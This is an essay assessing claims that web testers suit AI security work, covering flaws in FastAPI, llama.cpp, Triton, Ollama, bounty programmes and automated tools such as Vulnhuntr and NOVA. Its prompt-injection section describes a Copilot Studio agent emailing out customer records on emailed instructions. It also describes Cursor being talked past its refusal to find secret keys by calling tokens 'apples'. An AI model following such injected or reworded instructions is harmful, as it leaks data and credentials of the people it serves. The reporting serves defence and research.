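Software can normally match text against a pattern almost instantly. But in a badly built pattern, two parts may be able to match the same characters. If the match then fails near the end of the text, the software goes back and tries every other way of dividing those characters between the two parts. In the worst patterns, each extra character doubles the number of attempts, so 30 characters can require about a billion.

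An attacker therefore sends a header that almost matches. According to NVD's *CVE-2024-24762*, an entry in the US government's database of flaws, this can stall the server for minutes or more. Other users have to wait too, because the program handles requests in one main loop and can't start the next until the matching ends. The flaw affects only services that read form data, and it doesn't expose data or let an attacker run code. The developers fixed it in python-multipart 0.0.7 and FastAPI 0.109.1.

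A researcher can find this flaw without understanding machine learning. However, FastAPI is a general web framework that companies such as Microsoft, Uber and Netflix use, so the flaw is little evidence of how AI developers write software. It supports the narrower claim that a web tester can take down an AI service by attacking the ordinary software it depends on.

### What huntr paid for

Salvati's statement that 99% of huntr was traditional network services and web applications is weaker evidence, because huntr did not pay for attacks on models at the time. The figure does suggest that huntr had plenty of paid work for web testers, which matters to a potential recruit.

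Huntr later began paying for flaws in model files. Its *New top bounty* offered up to $1,500 for flaws in pickle files and up to $3,000 for those in other formats, and covered both unsafe deserialization and malicious functions hidden in a model. These became the programme's highest-paid bounties, according to Huntr's *GGUF File Format Vulnerabilities*, a guide to a format many people use to run language models on their own machines.

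Some of this work still suits a web tester. A list of Huntr articles published by Palo Alto Networks includes one about model formats that are zip or tar archives under another name. Software that unpacks them carelessly can write files outside the intended folder, which is path traversal again. But Huntr's *How to Hunt Vulnerabilities in Machine Learning Model File Formats* mentions buffer overflows, in which a program writes more data into a block of memory than the block can hold. Web testers seldom deal with these, because most web applications are written in languages that prevent them. Some of Huntr's best-paid work had therefore come to require skills beyond those Salvati said were enough.

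### Memory flaws

McInerney warned podcast listeners that finding buffer overflows in TensorFlow was a more advanced step, and that beginners would find something sooner by looking at web requests. A number of researchers have since turned to AI infrastructure and found both kinds of flaw.

Pwn2Own is a contest that pays researchers for working attacks on well-known products. In February 2025 its organisers announced an AI category with six targets for that year's event in Berlin. Teams made ten attempts on four of the targets and won $180,000 in total. Ventuzelo and Benazzouz, who run FuzzingLabs, a security company that took part, drew the lesson "Old bugs, new ecosystems" in *Breaking AI Inference Systems*.

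FuzzingLabs' own entry fits Salvati's argument well. It used command injection, which any experienced web tester would recognise. Nvidia's Triton put a model's name into a system command without checking it, so the team took over the server by loading a model whose name contained a command.

The largest prize, $40,000, went to Wiz for an attack on Redis, a general-purpose database that also has search features for AI. The attack relied on a use-after-free flaw, in which a program releases a piece of memory but keeps using it. If an attacker gets their own data into that memory in the meantime, the program may act on it.

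No team attacked Ollama at the contest, although at least two had tried to prepare for it. FuzzingLabs had an almost working attack that used a buffer overflow in Ollama's handling of model files, but the developers removed the flaw in a large rewrite two weeks before the event. The speaker in *Lethal Language Models*, a conference talk, also chose Ollama because of the new category, and failed at first but later succeeded through memory corruption in the same model-file handling.

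Ollama and many other local AI programs run models with llama.cpp. It is written in C and C++, which leave programmers to manage memory by hand. Tokarev and Itach (2026), in *Breaking Local AI Runtimes*, describe ten flaws they found in llama.cpp for the security company Cyera. Two are use-after-free flaws in its web server, which has an option to unload the model when nobody is using it. With this option on, the server could free the model's memory while still handling a request that needed it.

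To find such flaws, Tokarev and Itach first worked out how the program behaved when it ran one task at a time. They then laid out two simultaneous tasks on a timeline and looked for moments when one could free something the other still needed. Finally, they checked whether the real code allowed that timing, and built a test if it did.

They also note that the server has no authentication by default. A web tester would probably spot the missing login within minutes but never find the freed-memory flaw. The two mistakes are worse together because the missing login lets strangers reach the memory flaw. According to ThreatRoundup's *CVE-2026-137567* (2026), another part of llama.cpp had the same combination in November 2026, when an attacker could trigger a critical memory flaw without logging in.

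Salvati's phrase "almost no difference" fairly describes where a newcomer could start in 2024, but a team with only web skills would still miss some of the most serious flaws in the software that runs models.

### Is prompt injection a distraction?

McInerney's reassurance that networks would not be hacked through a language model concerned customer-service chatbots, and Salvati made an exception for serious mistakes.

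Wagenseil (2025) describes an attack on almost exactly that kind of system in *Sloppy AI defenses take cybersecurity back to the 1990s, researchers say*. Tamir Ishay Sharbat, a researcher at the security company Zenity, used Microsoft's Copilot Studio to build a customer-service agent modelled on one at the consultancy McKinsey. He emailed it instructions, and it emailed back customer records. The attack didn't require a server flaw or any action by an employee. Microsoft blocked the prompts he used, but his colleague Michael Bargury pointed out that an attacker can phrase the same instructions differently.

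Zenity also attacked Cursor, a coding assistant, after connecting it to a system for tracking support requests. Cursor refused to search for secret keys. Marina Simakov then told it that "apples" meant any text starting with the characters that usually begin an access token, and it found apples when she asked.

Sharbat stole data without breaking into a network, so McInerney's statement is still true if read literally. The Cursor attack comes closer to refuting it, because a stolen token may let an attacker into other systems. Salvati's exception is outdated because it treats giving an agent access to data such as customer records as a blunder. Companies now routinely do this on purpose, since a customer-service agent is much less useful if it can't see those records.

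Prompt injection resembles an old web flaw. Rebecca Lynch of Nvidia compared it to SQL injection, because language models have trouble telling instructions from data. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the user's data to the database separately, but language models have no equally reliable way to separate the two. Lynch's colleague Rich Harang therefore advised developers to assume that an attacker will control the model, and to restrict what it can access. Deciding what a program may access is ordinary security work, so the offensive researchers Salvati wants to recruit could help here too.

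Exploiting infrastructure flaws is still a more direct route for an attacker than manipulating an agent, which gives access only to what the agent can reach. Exploiting Ray's open job interface, for example, gives an attacker control of the machines. Putting infrastructure first was sensible advice in early 2024, but an organisation whose agents can read customer records or operate other software should now test both the infrastructure and the agents.

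On 30 June 2026, Huntr stopped accepting reports of flaws in open-source software, though it still accepts reports on model files. Its main business is now contests in which researchers attack AI agents.

### Publishing the attacks

Salvati contributed to ai-exploits, a collection that includes templates for scanning servers for known flaws and modules for Metasploit, a popular program for carrying out attacks. Protect AI says the tools are meant to help security teams test their own systems. Defenders can scan with the templates, and offensive researchers can use the modules to demonstrate the damage a flaw can cause.

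One release covered the FastAPI flaw and two others that huntr researchers had found. BentoML, a tool for serving models, had an unsafe deserialization flaw that let an attacker run code with a single request. Gradio, which builds web interfaces for models, let strangers read files on the server.

The obvious objection is that criminals can download the same tools. Protect AI answers that it had told the maintainers about the flaws and they had fixed them. That is reasonable, but a fix protects only the people who install it, and tens of thousands of n8n servers were still running releases with known critical flaws in July 2026. It also wouldn't apply to a flaw like Ray's open job interface, which had no fix for a long time.

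The templates are easier to justify than the modules. Defenders can use a template to check whether their server is vulnerable, which is what they most need to know. With a module, they can also prove that the vulnerability is exploitable, which may persuade a reluctant manager, but an unskilled attacker can use the same module without having to write the attack.

Withholding modules probably delays attackers less than it used to. Unit 42's *The Frontier AI Vulnerability Burst* warns that attackers can now use AI to work out an attack from a published fix, even without the newest model. Unit 42's parent company sells protection against such attacks, but the warning is plausible given what AI can now do with source code.

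### Vulnhuntr and its successors

Salvati had helped automate the search for vulnerabilities. The OffSecML Wiki credits him and McInerney with Vulnhuntr, a free tool for searching Python code, which Protect AI released in October 2024.

McInerney explains the method in Help Net Security's *Vulnhuntr*. A model couldn't process a whole project at once, and irrelevant code made it more likely to miss real flaws or report false ones. Vulnhuntr therefore has the model check whether each file handles input from remote users. If one does, the model requests each further piece of code the input passes through, and Vulnhuntr fetches it, until the model has the whole route. The model then examines this code for one type of flaw at a time, with a separate prompt for each.

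According to Dark Reading's *Open Source LLM Tool Sniffs Out Python Zero-Days* (2024), Vulnhuntr looks for seven types of flaw, including server-side request forgery, SQL injection, cross-site scripting and flaws that let an attacker read or overwrite files. It found more than a dozen previously unknown flaws in popular projects. One allowed remote code execution in Ragflow, and Kali Linux Tutorials' *Vulnhuntr* lists a server-side request forgery flaw in FastChat. In *Researchers Debut AI Tool That Helps Detect Zero-Days*, Asokan (2024) notes that the tool's results could vary between runs on the same project.

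Those seven types would make a good syllabus for the web testers Salvati was trying to recruit. But if the flaws are familiar enough for any web tester to find, a language model can find them too, which weakens the case for recruiting many people to look for them.

Automated systems have since improved a great deal. Irregular's *The Rise of Autonomous Vulnerability Research Capabilities in LLMs* reports that finalists in a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, detected 86% of the flaws planted in the test software, up from 37% a year earlier. In 2026 Unit 42 built NOVA, a system that works on a far larger scale than Vulnhuntr.

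| | Vulnhuntr (2024) | NOVA (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Languages | Python | Go, JavaScript, C, Java, PHP and others |
| Search | Follows user input along a set procedure | Agents decide where to look |
| Check on findings | The model's own confidence score | A working attack, repeated in a clean environment |
| Reported result | More than a dozen new flaws | 14,090 flaws in 3,915 projects, nearly all new |

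Only 4% of NOVA's findings were memory and calculation errors, and Unit 42 emphasises the access control flaws, path traversal and similar mistakes among the rest. This supports Salvati less strongly than it seems to, because the choice of projects affected the figure, much as huntr's rules affected the 99%. About 98% of the projects were in Go, JavaScript or TypeScript, which prevent most memory errors. The 39 projects in C and C++ were only 1% of the total but produced almost 14% of the flaws, and memory and resource errors dominated in those projects.

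NOVA is good evidence that AI can find old web flaws in huge numbers, but it gives little evidence about machine-learning tools in particular. NOVA grouped Python, the main language of MLOps tools, with Ruby, Lua, Perl and others in a category of just 12 projects.

APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026) describes another automated system, which needed manual steering when it first reproduced a crash in the OpenBSD operating system. After its developer improved the prompts and record-keeping, it ran the next investigations without steering. Automated searches still miss bugs, however. Cloudflare found that a single run of an early version of its system caught only about half the bugs that several runs did. When Unit 42 compared models on 14 projects, even the one that found the fewest flaws found 93 that no other model did. Unit 42 also thinks the best human researchers are still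 better at combining flaws into complex attacks.

### Who will fix the flaws?

Salvati also claims that many reviewers speed up a project's security work, but this depends on somebody having time to deal with their reports. Nvidia's response to Pwn2Own is encouraging. When it saw its products on the target list, it assigned four engineers to look for flaws, and they found more than 20 before the contest. Four of the seven attempts on Triton used flaws that Nvidia already knew about. But Nvidia did not release its fix for the model-name flaw until September 2025, and most open-source projects can't spare four engineers.

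Huntr had trouble keeping up with submissions. FuzzingLabs reported seven flaws in Ollama through the programme, and several went unassessed for months. One, reported in December 2024, could leak a user's login token. Huntr left it unassessed, and the CVE eventually went to another company whose AI tool had found the same flaw.

Tokarev and Itach could not complete the disclosure process with llama.cpp's maintainers. Five of the ten flaws they found were still unpatched in June 2026, so they published patches themselves.

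AI has lengthened the queue of vulnerability reports. The Apache Software Foundation says most of the reports it receives are now written with some help from language models, and those from huntr seemed especially "sloppy". In 2026 HackerOne, a bug bounty company, paused new submissions to the Internet Bug Bounty, which had paid bounties for flaws in open-source software since 2012. HackerOne said AI-assisted research had upset the balance between finding flaws and fixing them, according to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*. Four fifths of the programme's payouts had gone to finding flaws.

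Huntr cited the burden on maintainers as a major reason for closing its open-source programme. It also said that any reports it had not processed by 31 July 2026 would stay private, so some maintainers may never hear about reported flaws. Huntr's *Participation Terms* now require contributors to assign their rights in their findings to Palo Alto Networks and not to disclose the findings to anyone else. The company may pass findings on, but a researcher who wants to help an open-source project would do better to contact the project directly.

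On the podcast, Salvati mentioned that huntr let researchers submit a patch along with a flaw, and said this would look good on a résumé. This was a minor part of his pitch, but it may now be the most useful, because most projects need someone who can check existing reports and write reliable fixes more than they need another report.
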